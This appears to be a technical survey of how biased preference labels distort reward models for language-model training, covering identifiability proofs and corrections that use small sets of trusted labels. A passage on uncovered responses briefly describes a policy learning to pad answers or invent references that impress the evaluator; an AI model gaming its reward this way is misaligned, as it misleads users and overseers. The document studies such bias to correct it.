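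Im and Grigas consider instance-dependent noise where the two flip rates for each item add up to at most ρ, with ρ below 1. A classifier's excess error is how much more often it gets the clean label wrong than the best possible classifier does. Im and Grigas prove that for any method that sees only noisy labels, and for any number of labels, some combination of clean labels and noise produces an expected excess error of at least ρ/16. This is a minimax lower bound, which limits what even the best method can guarantee in the worst case.

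The proof also uses two worlds that produce the same data. With ρ = 0.4, suppose that in one world an item's clean label is positive 62.5 percent of the time, and labellers record 20 percent of the positives as negatives. In the other world, the clean label is positive only 37.5 percent of the time, and labellers record 20 percent of the negatives as positives. The recorded labels are evenly split either way, so any classifier's prediction is a guess. A wrong guess adds 25 percentage points to the error rate on that item.

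Im and Grigas make the problem easier in two ways, and the bound still holds. They limit how many items have clean labels close to an even split, and they include items whose clean labels are certain, called anchor points. Under class-conditional noise, anchor points are very useful because the share of wrong labels on one of them is the flip rate for its whole class. When each item has its own flip rates, that share can't be used to estimate the rates for other items.

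The length-biased evaluator fits this noise model. One-sided flips towards the long response can reproduce the bonus of 1.5, with a flip rate that is always below 1 − e^(−1.5), or 0.78. The general bound for ρ = 0.78 is an excess error of about 5 percentage points, but that figure is for the worst noise in the whole class, not for this evaluator. For the mix of pairs in the table, the loss can be calculated directly. In the quarter of pairs where the winner differs between the two worlds, always choosing the long response lowers overall accuracy by 11.6 points in the padding world, and always choosing the short one lowers it by 6.1 points in the detail world. The method with the smallest worst-case loss would choose at random with suitable odds, and it would still lose 4 points in each world.

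Im and Grigas also prove that ordinary training on the noisy labels has an excess error of at most 3ρ, plus a term that shrinks as the data grows. Since this upper limit and the lower limit are both proportional to ρ, they conclude that corrections are unnecessary unless the developer makes further assumptions. This is true only of how the worst-case error scales with ρ. The two limits differ by a factor of 48, and at ρ = 0.4 the upper one exceeds 100 percent, so it is uninformative there. A correction can still help a great deal on a particular dataset if its assumptions hold for that dataset.

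Assuming that errors do not depend on the item is not always enough to separate bias from preference. In *Bayes Classifier Cannot Be Learned from Noisy Responses with Unknown Noise Rates*, Bakshi and Maity (2023) assume class-conditional noise with unknown flip rates. They prove that even when the learner has the full distribution of noisy labels and the true share of each class, the best classifier for the clean labels is identifiable only if there are exactly two classes and each makes up half of the items.

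For two classes the proof comes down to a threshold. Let s be the true share of class 1, s′ its share among the noisy labels, and ε the chance that an item of the other class receives the label of class 1. The best classifier assigns an item to class 1 when its observed probability of that label is at least

[s′ + ε(2s − 1)] / (2s)

The values of s and s′ are known, but ε is not. If s is one half, the term containing ε disappears and the threshold is s′. Otherwise the threshold depends on ε, which the data may not determine.

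Bakshi and Maity ran a simulation in which 35 percent of the items belonged to class 1 but 60 percent were labelled class 1. Those shares could arise if labellers wrongly put 40 percent of the other items in class 1 (ε = 0.4) and missed almost none of its true members, or if they wrongly put 50 percent there (ε = 0.5) and missed 21 percent of the true members. The classification threshold is 0.686 in the first case and 0.643 in the second, so whether an item with an observed probability of 0.65 is above the threshold depends on which flip rates are correct.

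Comparisons in random order fit the exception if the class is the position of the better response, because shuffling guarantees an even split. A method can then recover the winners without knowing the flip rates. But shuffling doesn't ensure that the longer response is better in half the pairs, so the exception doesn't help with length. It also doesn't cover evaluators who can declare a tie, because there are then three classes.

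With three or more equally common classes, the proof resembles the two-world argument. Suppose labellers consistently called class B "A", class C "B" and class A "C". Someone who saw only the labels could not distinguish this from correct labelling in a world where the classes themselves were rearranged to match.

### Behaviour does not determine a reward

A reward model has to score options, not just rank them, because reinforcement learning uses the size of each reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied the problem of inferring rewards from human behaviour in general. They describe a person as a reward R and a planner p, a function that takes a reward and returns behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's reasoning, mistakes and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour p(R) and wants to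 know R.

Even an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation cannot rule out any reward from that behaviour alone. The proof pairs any reward with a planner that ignores it and always returns the observed behaviour. The same behaviour is therefore compatible with the person wanting the opposite of what they chose and being very bad at getting it.

A system that acts on its guess could face severe consequences. Regret is the reward lost by not taking the best available course of action. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the system does, its regret is at least half the maximum under some reward function that remains possible.

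The two-world proof is a restricted case of the same ambiguity. The behaviour is the evaluator's choice on every pair, and the planner either adds b to the reward or leaves it unchanged. This case is harder to dismiss than the general theorem, which includes a strange planner that makes the evaluator's choices unrelated to the target preference. Few developers would believe that, but they could easily believe that an evaluator somewhat overvalues long answers, or that a user benefits from them. Allowing only sensible planners rules out many possible rewards but still leaves more than one.

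Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) found in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that comparisons can leave the reward ambiguous even when evaluators make no mistakes. They studied comparisons of short stretches of behaviour, such as a few moves by an agent on a grid. Most researchers assume that people prefer the stretch with the higher sum of rewards. Suppose the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Changing the −1 to +1 adds the same total to any two stretches of equal length, so no preference changes, but the agent now earns the most reward by avoiding the goal and moving forever.

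As an alternative, Knox and colleagues assume that people judge how far each stretch falls short of the best possible decisions. In one of their examples, the first stretch ends with a fast car about to hit a wall, and in the second the car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first may have the higher sum of rewards, because the crash hasn't happened yet, but the second reflects better driving. They prove that if people compare stretches this way, unlimited comparisons identify a reward with the same best behaviour as the true one.

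This positive result is compatible with the two-world proof because it assumes that the true reward generated the preferences, so it does not cover an evaluator who departs systematically from that reward. It does show how much depends on the assumed link between a reward and a choice. Some assumptions about that link lead to different predictions, and Knox and colleagues found that theirs predicted real human preferences better. The padding world and the detail world lead to identical predictions, so no similar test can distinguish them.

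### Would the simplest explanation be right?

Scientists always have many theories that fit the same observations, and they often succeed by preferring simple ones. Perhaps a learning system could find the right division between reward and bias the same way. The formal version of this objection measures an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A simplicity prior then halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit of program length.

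In the length example, a simplicity prior will either hardly distinguish the two worlds or favour the one without bias, even when the evaluator is biased. A program for the padding world must contain r and b and assign b to the evaluator. Assigning b to the target instead gives a program for the detail world of almost the same length. The detail world may have an even shorter program, since it requires only the sum r + b. The explanation with an unbiased evaluator is therefore never more than a small constant longer than the explanation with a biased evaluator.

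Armstrong and Mindermann make a broader argument in two steps. The first concerns three absurd explanations that fit any behaviour:

- The person wants nothing and follows a fixed set of behaviours.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do, and pursues it perfectly.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing exactly what they do, and pursues the lowest reward perfectly.

A short program can build each of these absurd explanations from a description of the behaviour. Any sensible explanation also generates the behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than the behaviour's shortest description. The absurd explanations are therefore among the simplest, within a constant that depends on the programming language. By a similar argument, reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner in a sensible explanation gives another explanation of about the same complexity. Under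 this second explanation of an ordinary evaluator, bad answers have the highest reward and the evaluator reliably picks the answer with the lowest reward.

This step has been proved for languages in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. The second step is a conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. A reasonable explanation must specify how large each bias is in each situation. In a well-known experiment, for example, irrelevant numbers affected what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The absurd explanations omit these details. Armstrong and Mindermann add that thinkers have searched for a simple account of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

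They also consider some obvious repairs. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the first absurd explanation, because a program that follows fixed behaviours takes no longer to run than the behaviours themselves. Penalising only the reward's complexity favours an empty reward, and penalising only the planner's complexity favours the explanation that the person is perfectly rational and wanted everything they did. For the length-biased evaluator, a penalty on the reward would move the length bonus into the bias, as the padding world requires. But unless something else stopped it, the same penalty would also move accuracy and helpfulness into the bias.

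The strongest reply is to accept the proofs but reject the conjecture. A reasonable explanation may be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate human behaviour. People act partly because they want things and reason about how to get them, so the shortest program for their behaviour might compute it from those wants. The absurd explanations would then have to contain that program plus extra code, and a search that began with the shortest programs would find the reasonable explanation first. The additional facts about bias would not make the program longer, because it would need them anyway to predict the behaviour.

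An analogy from physics also supports the reply. Physicists divide the history of the universe into initial conditions and laws. A short program could turn the correct theory into an absurd one with empty initial conditions and a single law listing everything that happens, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. If the absurd theory is just 10 bits longer, a simplicity prior favours the correct one by 1,024 to 1. A simplicity prior can therefore strongly favour one of two theories that count as "about as simple" in the proofs, although the size and even the direction of a small difference in length can depend on the choice of programming language.

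This is a good reply to the claim that simplicity must lead to an absurd explanation, a claim Armstrong and Mindermann have not proved, but it helps much less with the length-biased evaluator. Suppose the shortest program for the evaluator's choices contains r and b as separate parts, perhaps because one part checks accuracy and another responds to length. A simplicity prior might then find both parts, but the program would predict the same choices whether the developer called b a mistake or a preference. A physicist who only needs to predict events can leave that question open, whereas a developer has to decide which parts of the evaluator's behaviour a policy should serve.

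### How far background knowledge helps

People tell mistakes from preferences all the time, and they often agree on which is which. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and argue that observation alone cannot supply them.

They give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards would beat, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want money and have worked out that Bob probably doesn't have those cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think his confidence means he does have them. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

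The first explanation would be much more plausible if we could see Alice's reasoning and it relied on the odds of the cards. Her behaviour in other games, especially games in which she knew Bob's cards, would also be informative. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that in practice we could find out what Alice wants in this way, but point out that our reading of other people's behaviour already relies on many normative assumptions.

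The same applies to an evaluator. Suppose records show that an evaluator picked the longer answer after three seconds, without scrolling to the end. Most developers would conclude that the extra detail had not persuaded the evaluator. That inference is sensible and is evidence for the padding world, but it relies on a record of reading time, which is not part of the comparison, and on the assumption that a choice made without reading does not reflect the target preference. An evaluator's statement that they dislike padding would also help, if the developer assumes that the evaluator is sincere and knows their own preferences.

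Suppose such knowledge justifies 90 percent confidence in the padding world. Each label has the same probability in both worlds, so after a million comparisons the developer's confidence should still be 90 percent. If the developer sets the length coefficient to 0, the average error is 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15, far below the 0.75 in the proof. This is consistent with the proof, which concerns the worse of the two worlds, because the average gives that world only 10 percent of the weight. The low average error depends entirely on the background knowledge, and if the 90 percent is unjustified, more comparisons will not correct it.

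Background knowledge is most reliable for judging crude explanations of an evaluator's choices. Almost everyone would reject the idea that an evaluator wants bad answers and always fails to choose them, and many would agree that repeating a paragraph doesn't improve an answer. Background knowledge is less reliable for features that are sometimes useful, such as lists. The people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study shared the reward models' preference for lists. A list may be easier to use or may only look better organised, and we can't tell from common sense how much of the preference comes from each.

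People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study they cite, participants disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A developer's common sense is therefore a better guide to the direction of a bias than to its size. To estimate a coefficient somewhere between 0 and 1.5, a developer needs observations that are more likely in one world than in the other, padding or detail, such as trusted labels.

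## Correcting bias with a small set of trusted labels

The ordinary evaluator makes the same choices in the padding world and the detail world, but an evaluator who follows the target preference chooses differently in each. Trusted labels come from a source that the developer assumes follows the target preference, such as a careful expert or a test that a program must pass. They usually cost much more than ordinary labels, so a developer can afford only a small set. The developer can still use that set to measure the bias in a much larger collection of ordinary labels and then subtract it.

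### How many trusted labels it takes

Take pairs in which r scores the short response A 1.0 above the long response B. The ordinary evaluator picks A with probability 0.378 in both worlds. A trusted evaluator picks A with probability 0.731 in the padding world and 0.378 in the detail world. If the developer collects trusted labels on 100 such pairs and the padding world is the real one, the share that favours A has a standard error of

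√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.731 × 0.269 / 100) = 0.044

The two worlds' predictions differ by 0.353, which is about eight standard errors with 100 labels and leaves almost no doubt about which world is real. Even 20 labels would be enough to identify the right one roughly 95 percent of the time.

Measuring the size of the bias is harder. The standard error of a logit is 1/√(np(1 − p)), which is 0.23 for these 100 trusted labels. If thousands of ordinary labels have already established that the observed logit is −0.5, the estimated length bonus is 1.5, with a margin of error of about 0.45. Halving that margin takes 400 trusted labels. A smaller bonus of 0.3 would need about 226 to be two standard errors from zero.

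These figures are for one kind of comparison. An evaluator might reward length heavily in medical answers and hardly at all in jokes. A developer who wanted the same precision for 20 kinds of comparison would need 2,000 trusted labels. To use fewer, the developer has to assume that the bias is similar across similar comparisons.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a general method for combining a few trusted measurements with many predictions that are easier to obtain. The method requires no assumptions about how the predictions err. In preference data, these predictions are the labels of an ordinary evaluator or an AI judge.

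Suppose the developer has ordinary labels on 10,000 of the example pairs, and both kinds of label on another 100.

1. Average the ordinary labels on the large set. The share for A is 0.378.
2. Compare the two kinds of label on the small set. If 73 trusted labels and 38 ordinary labels favour A, the gap is 0.35.
3. Add the gap to the first average, which gives 0.728, close to the target of 0.731.

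The expected result is q + (p − q) = p. The ordinary evaluator's preference, q, cancels out whatever its value, so the developer doesn't need to know the flip rate or have a list of suspected features.

To train a model, the developer applies the same steps to the loss. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, write the corrected loss as

(cheap loss on the large set) − [(cheap loss on the small set) − (trusted loss on the small set)]

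Here the cheap loss uses ordinary labels and the trusted loss uses trusted ones. If both sets come from the same population, the two cheap losses have the same expected value and cancel, which leaves the expected trusted loss. The slopes show the effect on the example pair. For a fitted reward difference d, the slope of the corrected loss is

(σ(d) − q) − [(σ(d) − q) − (σ(d) − p)] = σ(d) − p

The minimum is therefore at the target logit of 1.0 instead of the observed logit of −0.5.

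The cancellation fails if the small set is unrepresentative. A developer who sends only the hardest pairs to experts measures the bias only on hard pairs. Song and colleagues describe versions that correct for known sampling probabilities, but every kind of pair must have a reasonable chance of selection. The correction also fails if the cheap labels come from a model trained on the trusted ones. A judge that has memorised the 100 trusted labels agrees with all of them, so the estimated gap is zero even if the judge is badly biased on other pairs. Developers who have to train the judge on their trusted labels can use the method in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which splits the labels into parts and compares each part with the predictions of a model trained on the others.

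### When the ordinary labels help

A bias-corrected estimate can be less precise than one based on the trusted labels alone. On the 100 example pairs, an ordinary label does not help predict the trusted label on the same pair, because both vary at random around fixed probabilities, so subtracting one from the other only adds noise. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.066, compared with 0.044 for the trusted labels, so the developer would do better to ignore the ordinary labels.

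Ordinary labels become useful when they vary with the trusted labels across pairs. Song and colleagues show that, when trusted labels are scarce, the correction improves precision if the variance of the ordinary labels is less than twice their covariance with the trusted ones. In the earlier mix, the shorter response is better in a quarter of the pairs and the longer one in the rest. The ordinary labels there have a variance of 0.128, and twice the covariance is only 0.052, so the correction still makes the estimate less precise. But the developer could replace each ordinary label with the evaluator's estimated preference probability for that pair, for example from a reward model fitted to the large set. The variance of the labels then falls to 0.017, while the covariance stays the same. The correction now reduces the variance of the estimate by 15 percent, as much as having about 17 percent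 more trusted labels would.

As a safeguard, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, multiply both terms computed from the cheap labels by a weight λ, so that λ = 1 gives the original correction and λ = 0 uses only the trusted labels. The bias still cancels because both terms have the same weight, and *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that this holds for any fixed λ. The developer can then choose the λ that gives the estimate the smallest variance. For the 100 example pairs, that λ is zero.

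The choice of λ is uncertain when there are few trusted labels. *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives a rule of thumb, derived for normally distributed data, for a version that estimates λ on one half of the trusted labels and applies it to the other. By this rule, the cheap labels help only if their correlation with the trusted labels is above 1/√(n/2 − 2), which is 0.14 for 100 trusted labels. In the mix of pairs, the correlation is 0.15 for single ordinary labels, just above the threshold, and 0.41 for the estimated probabilities.

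AI judges can also replace only some of the trusted labels developers need to evaluate new models. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of trusted labels required by more than half. Even with unlimited AI labels, 100 trusted labels would then give an estimate no more precise than 200 trusted labels alone. The reductions in their experiments were even smaller.

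### Why pooling the labels leaves the bias in place

A simpler plan is to add the trusted labels to the ordinary ones and train on everything. With 10,000 ordinary and 100 trusted labels on the example pairs, the pooled probability of choosing A is 0.381, and the fitted logit moves from −0.50 to −0.49. The trusted labels would have to make up 35 percent of the data before A became the more likely choice, and its lead would still be too small.

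Pooling N ordinary labels with n trusted labels leaves a fraction N/(N + n) of the gap between q and p, and this fraction approaches 1 as more ordinary labels are collected. Giving each trusted label extra weight reduces the remaining bias but removes it only if the ordinary labels get zero weight. Prediction-powered inference instead uses the trusted labels to measure the ordinary evaluator's error, so a small set can correct a collection of any size.

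### Debiased DPO

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the correction to DPO. They have N pairs labelled by an AI judge and n pairs with both a human label and an AI label. Their debiased DPO minimizes

(1/N) Σ L(AI label) − (1/n) Σ w · [L(AI label) − L(human label)]

where L is the ordinary DPO loss and w is a weight for each pair.

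When the two labels on a pair agree, the bracket is zero. When the human picks A and the AI judge picks B, the bracket equals d, the reward difference the policy currently assigns in favour of A. Subtracting d gives the policy a constant push towards A, however large d already is. If the large set of AI labels contains similar pairs, their labels counteract this push, and training settles at the target preference. On a pair unlike any in the large set, a very flexible policy could keep raising d without limit. Xia and colleagues rule this out in their theory by bounding the complexity of the policies.

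The weight w is needed if the human-labelled responses came from a different model than the AI-labelled ones. Suppose half of the human-labelled pairs have a better short response and half have a better long one. The ordinary evaluator overstates the preference for the longer response by 0.353 on the first kind and 0.193 on the second, an average of 0.273. Only a quarter of the pairs in the large set are of the first kind, so the correct average there is 0.233. Subtracting 0.273 from the observed 0.849 gives 0.575 instead of the target of 0.616. Weighting the first kind by 0.5 and the second by 1.5 fixes the error. To calculate such weights, Debiased DPO divides each response's probability under the model that produced the AI-labelled responses by its probability under the model that produced the human-labelled ones, then multiplies the ratios for the two responses.

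These ratios can be extreme for long responses. If one model gives every word-piece in a 200-piece response a probability 5 percent higher than the other model does, the ratio is 1.05^200, or about 17,000. A single pair with that weight would dominate the correction. Xia and colleagues assume that the ratios stay within fixed bounds and that some policy in the class can represent the true human reward.

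Under these assumptions, they bound the reward lost by the trained policy with three terms:

- The first shrinks as √(1/N), where N counts the AI labels.
- The second shrinks as √(ν/n), where ν is the rate at which human and AI labels disagree.
- The third grows with the error in the weights.

A low ν means that fewer human labels suffice, but ν includes random disagreement as well as bias. Two careful, unbiased evaluators who each choose A with probability 0.731 disagree on 39 percent of such pairs.

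In the main experiments, Xia and colleagues started with labels they treated as correct. They reversed 40 percent of these labels at random to imitate an AI judge, then restored the correct labels on a random fifth of the pairs. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the trained policy's response beat a comparison response. For film reviews, the comparison response came from the starting model, and a sentiment classifier determined which response was more positive. For summaries and dialogue, the comparison response came from the dataset, and an AI judge picked the better response.

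| Task | DPO on mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, real AI annotator | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The first three rows show that the correction works, but they do not test it on systematic bias. A developer who knew the flip rate could have used robust DPO without any trusted labels. The human-labelled pairs were also a random sample of the AI-labelled ones, so every weight was 1 and the reweighting had no effect.

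The last row is more informative because the errors in the cheap labels could follow any feature of the responses. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, supplied those labels, and a much larger one, Qwen3-30B, took the place of the human. Their labels matched on 62 percent of the pairs. Debiased DPO closed about 60 percent of the gap between mixed and correct labels, compared with 92 percent in the dialogue test with random flips. The two tests used different pairs and judges, so the comparison is rough.

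No baseline was trained on the trusted fifth alone, so the experiments show that correcting the AI labels works better than mixing them in uncorrected, but not that adding corrected AI labels works better than using the trusted labels alone.

### The identity-preference variant

Xia and colleagues also correct identity preference optimization (IPO), which, unlike DPO, does not assume the Bradley–Terry model and directly maximises the probability that a response from the policy beats one from the starting model. Their version, DIPO, uses the AI judge's estimate of this probability and subtracts a weighted average of the judge's errors on the human-labelled pairs. It has to recalculate the weights during training because the policy changes. The benefit is that the judge's error and the error in modelling where the human-labelled responses came from affect the main bias term only through their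 product. If each error is 10 percent in suitable units, the product is 1 percent.

DIPO beat ordinary IPO on mixed labels in every test. On film reviews, its win rate was 87.4 percent, compared with 79.9 for IPO and 96.4 for IPO with correct labels. On summaries with randomly flipped labels, DIPO reached 71.7 percent, compared with 66.2 for IPO and 85.3 for IPO with correct labels. However, Sampled IPO, an uncorrected variant that trains on a fixed set of comparisons, scored 73.1 percent on the same summaries. When two AI models labeled the summaries, Sampled IPO beat DIPO by almost 7 points at the more random of two sampling settings and lost by about 2 points at the other. The correction helps the method Xia and colleagues added it to, but on summaries the choice of training method mattered about as much.

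### ABC-Align and the cost of removing all bias

Every correction described so far aims to remove the bias completely. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can be a mistake when trusted labels are very scarce, because a noisy correction may do more damage than a small bias.

Their method changes the gradient, the direction in which each training step moves the model. Let T be the gradient from trusted labels on the small set, C the gradient from cheap labels on the same pairs, and C′ the gradient from cheap labels on the large set. ABC-Align uses

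aT + (1 − a − b)C + bC′

If the correct gradient is G and the cheap labels shift it by B, the expected values are G for T and G + B for both C and C′. The expected value of the mixture is

aG + (1 − a)(G + B) = G + (1 − a)B

The remaining bias is therefore (1 − a)B, and b affects only the noise. Setting a = 1 gives the unbiased methods, with b serving as λ. Setting a = 0 and b = 1 means training only on the large set's cheap labels.

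With a = 1, the noise cannot fall below a floor, however many cheap labels the developer collects. If σ² is the variance of the gradient from one trusted label and ρ is the correlation between trusted and cheap gradients on the same pair, that floor is

σ²(1 − ρ²) / n

Cheap labels can cancel only the part of the sampling noise that they share with the trusted labels. The rest shrinks only as more trusted labels are collected, so adding cheap labels cannot remove all the noise unless the two kinds of label are perfectly correlated. With a correlation of 0.41, 83 percent of the variance would remain however many cheap labels were added.

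Frankel and colleagues derive the value of a that minimises the sum of squared bias and variance when cheap labels are unlimited. Writing F for the floor, it is

a = B² / (B² + F)

Suppose F is 0.01. For a small bias of B = 0.05, the best a is 0.2, and the expected squared error is 0.002, a fifth of the lowest error any unbiased method can achieve. For a large bias of 0.5, the best a is 0.96, and the advantage is almost gone. In practice nobody knows B, so during training ABC-Align estimates the relevant quantities from the trusted labels and adjusts a and b.

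This trade-off weights squared bias and variance equally. When training uses fresh trusted labels at each step, noise pushes the model in different directions and partly cancels over many steps, but bias pushes it the same way every time. The comparison is fairer to ABC-Align if training reuses one small set, because the sampling error in that set also repeats. Frankel and colleagues acknowledge the persistent bias and describe an extension that gradually removes it.

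### ABC-Align with biased teachers

The cleanest test used simulated responses with 20 numerical features. The true reward was a weighted sum of the features, and the teacher that supplied the cheap labels used slightly wrong weights. Frankel and colleagues trained reward models on 50 trusted and 5,000 cheap labels while increasing the teacher's bias in steps from 0 to 1. ABC-Align was nearly as accurate as training on cheap labels alone when the teacher was accurate, and its accuracy declined gradually as the bias grew. Its advantage was largest on close pairs, where 50 trusted labels provide little information.

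This bias is systematic but mild. The vector of true weights typically has a length of about 4.5, and the strongest bias adds an error of length 1 in a random direction. A teacher with this strongest bias ranks only about 7 percent of pairs wrongly. By contrast, the length-biased evaluator favours the worse response most of the time on a quarter of the pairs.

In a second test, Frankel and colleagues trained the output layer of a language model as a reward model. They kept the original labels on 5 percent of the Skywork pairs, about 3,900, and used other models to label the rest. They report that these teacher models' disagreements with the original labels were concentrated on styles such as wordiness and formatting. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs. PP-SSL is an earlier method that keeps *a* at 1 and adjusts only *b*.

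| Teacher | Teacher's agreement with original labels | Trusted only | Pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Random | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Pooling did worse than using the trusted labels alone once the teacher was poor, while both corrected methods did at least as well as the trusted labels alone. A random teacher's labels contain no information about preferences, yet adding them raised ABC-Align's accuracy by 5 points. The random labels may have reduced overfitting, or the gain may be due to chance, since the table doesn't report how much results varied between runs. The best teacher agreed with the held-out labels 82 percent of the time, more often than any of the trained models did, so a developer who had that teacher could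 have used it directly as the reward model.

The remaining reward-model and DPO results use randomly flipped labels. With 5 percent trusted labels and 10 percent of the others flipped, ABC-Align reached 72 percent accuracy in DPO training, compared with 69 for PP-SSL, 67 for pooled labels and 64 for trusted labels alone. These results support the claim that accepting some bias can reduce noise, but they provide little evidence about a bias strong enough to reverse preferences.

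### Responses the trusted labels do not cover

Training changes what the policy writes, so its responses may come to differ from those in the trusted set. If the trusted pairs contain responses of up to 500 words and the policy learns to write 2,000, the trusted labels can be used to estimate how much the ordinary evaluator overvalues 500-word responses, but not whether that overvaluation grows, levels off or reverses at greater lengths. The policy might also learn to do something that appears in no trusted response, such as inventing references that impress the ordinary evaluator.

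Reweighting can make rare kinds of pairs count for more, but it cannot make up for a kind that is absent. DIPO's guarantee therefore requires that the model that generated the human-labelled responses give every relevant response a reasonable probability. This requirement becomes harder to meet as the policy moves away from that model.

The direct solution is to keep collecting trusted labels on the current policy's responses. Frankel and colleagues did this for school mathematics, where a program can check an answer. At each step the policy wrote eight solutions to every problem. A reward model scored all of them, and the program also checked the solutions to a small share of the problems. Under ABC-Align, the policy solved 72.1 percent of held-out problems when 5 percent of the problems were checked, and 75.2 percent when 30 percent were checked. PP-SSL scored 1.5 to 2 percentage points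 lower. The program checked the same new solutions that the reward model scored, so its labels stayed current as the policy changed.

### What makes a label trusted

Trusted labels can contain errors, but those errors must not favour the features whose influence the developer wants to measure. Suppose the expert also likes length and adds 0.5 to the longer response's score. The expert then picks A with probability 0.622, and the correction moves the model to that value instead of 0.731. This removes only the difference between the two evaluators' biases, which is 1.0 of the original 1.5. If the expert shared the whole bias, the estimated gap would be zero, and the agreement would falsely reassure the developer. The two-world proof also applies to the trusted source, so the developer cannot establish from its comparisons that it deserves trust.

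Debiased DPO and ABC-Align both treat human labels, or stand-ins for them, as the truth and correct AI labels towards them. This helps with biases that AI judges have and people lack, but it would not remove a bias that people have. For example, it would keep the preference for lists that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in people, whether or not the lists improved the answers. The same mathematics could correct ordinary annotators' labels towards those of experts, but neither paper tests that.

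The experiments of Xia and colleagues also show that the correction depends on which source the developer chooses to trust. Qwen3-30B was the trusted annotator in one experiment, where Qwen3-1.7B was the poor one, but it was the poor annotator in another, where a different model provided the trusted labels.

Verified outcomes are the least open to this problem. A program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem does not give a higher score for length or confidence. But it measures only part of what a user may want, since a correct answer can come with an explanation nobody can follow. Many questions also have no answer that a program can check.

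Expert review covers more of the target, but it costs more and the standard is less certain. *EuroExec* (2026) used experts to assess language models on decisions that European executives face. Its stated limitations are that another group of experts would have produced different numbers, and that adding newer models becomes impractical once the original experts are no longer available. Correcting towards such a panel fits a model to that panel's judgement, so it makes sense to measure how much panels differ before treating one as the target.

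Developers are also tempted to use a model to extend a few expert labels to more items. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) evaluated AI judges of code quality on 54 software directories. Experts had scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated on those 15 scored the other 39. The paper describes this as a weakness, because most of its agreement figures compare a judge with another model. Prediction-powered inference could in principle use the 15 expert scores to correct the model's scores, but the model was calibrated on those same 15, so the developer would have to recalibrate it with some of them held back. By the rule of thumb from *No Free Lunch*, the model's scores would also need a correlation of at least 0.43 with the experts' scores to improve on using the 15 expert scores alone.

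## What several evaluators and controlled comparisons add

Trusted labels are expensive, and sometimes no available source clearly follows the target preference. A developer can instead ask several evaluators to label the same pairs, or compare responses that differ in one known way. Both methods provide information that ordinary comparisons don't, but the developer still needs a further judgement to infer the target preference from it.

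### Estimating error rates from agreement

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the right answers, as is often the case when doctors assess patients. Its latent-class model assumes that every item has a hidden true class. Stan's *data coding models* gives the formulas, in which each observer has a separate set of response probabilities for each true class. The crucial assumption is conditional independence, which means that among items of the same class, one observer's error doesn't make another's more likely.

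Under that assumption, agreement contains information about accuracy. Suppose evaluator i picks the better of two responses with probability aᵢ, whichever response comes first. Let cᵢⱼ be the rate at which evaluators i and j agree minus the rate at which they disagree. Then

cᵢⱼ = (2aᵢ − 1)(2aⱼ − 1)

Three evaluators give three such equations, and combining them isolates each accuracy:

(2a₁ − 1)² = c₁₂ · c₁₃ / c₂₃

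If the first two evaluators agree on 74 percent of pairs, the first and third on 66 percent, and the second and third on 62 percent, the three values of c are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The formula gives 0.64, so the first evaluator is right 90 percent of the time. The same calculation, still without any known correct answers, gives 80 percent for the second evaluator and 70 percent for the third.

Dawid and Skene's model also covers more than two classes and error rates that differ between classes. They fit it with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between estimating the true classes from the current error rates and re-estimating the error rates from those classes.

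Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023) show in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* that with C classes, the model is identifiable if and only if each item has at least 2C − 1 labels. Two classes require three labels because pairs with the same error rates have three unknowns: the share of pairs whose true label is A, the chance of recording A when the truth is A, and the chance of recording A when the truth is B. One label per pair provides only one number, the share of A labels. With three labels per pair, A can appear zero, one, two or three times. The shares of those four outcomes sum to 1, so they provide three independent numbers. If evaluators can also declare a tie, there are three classes and each pair needs five labels.

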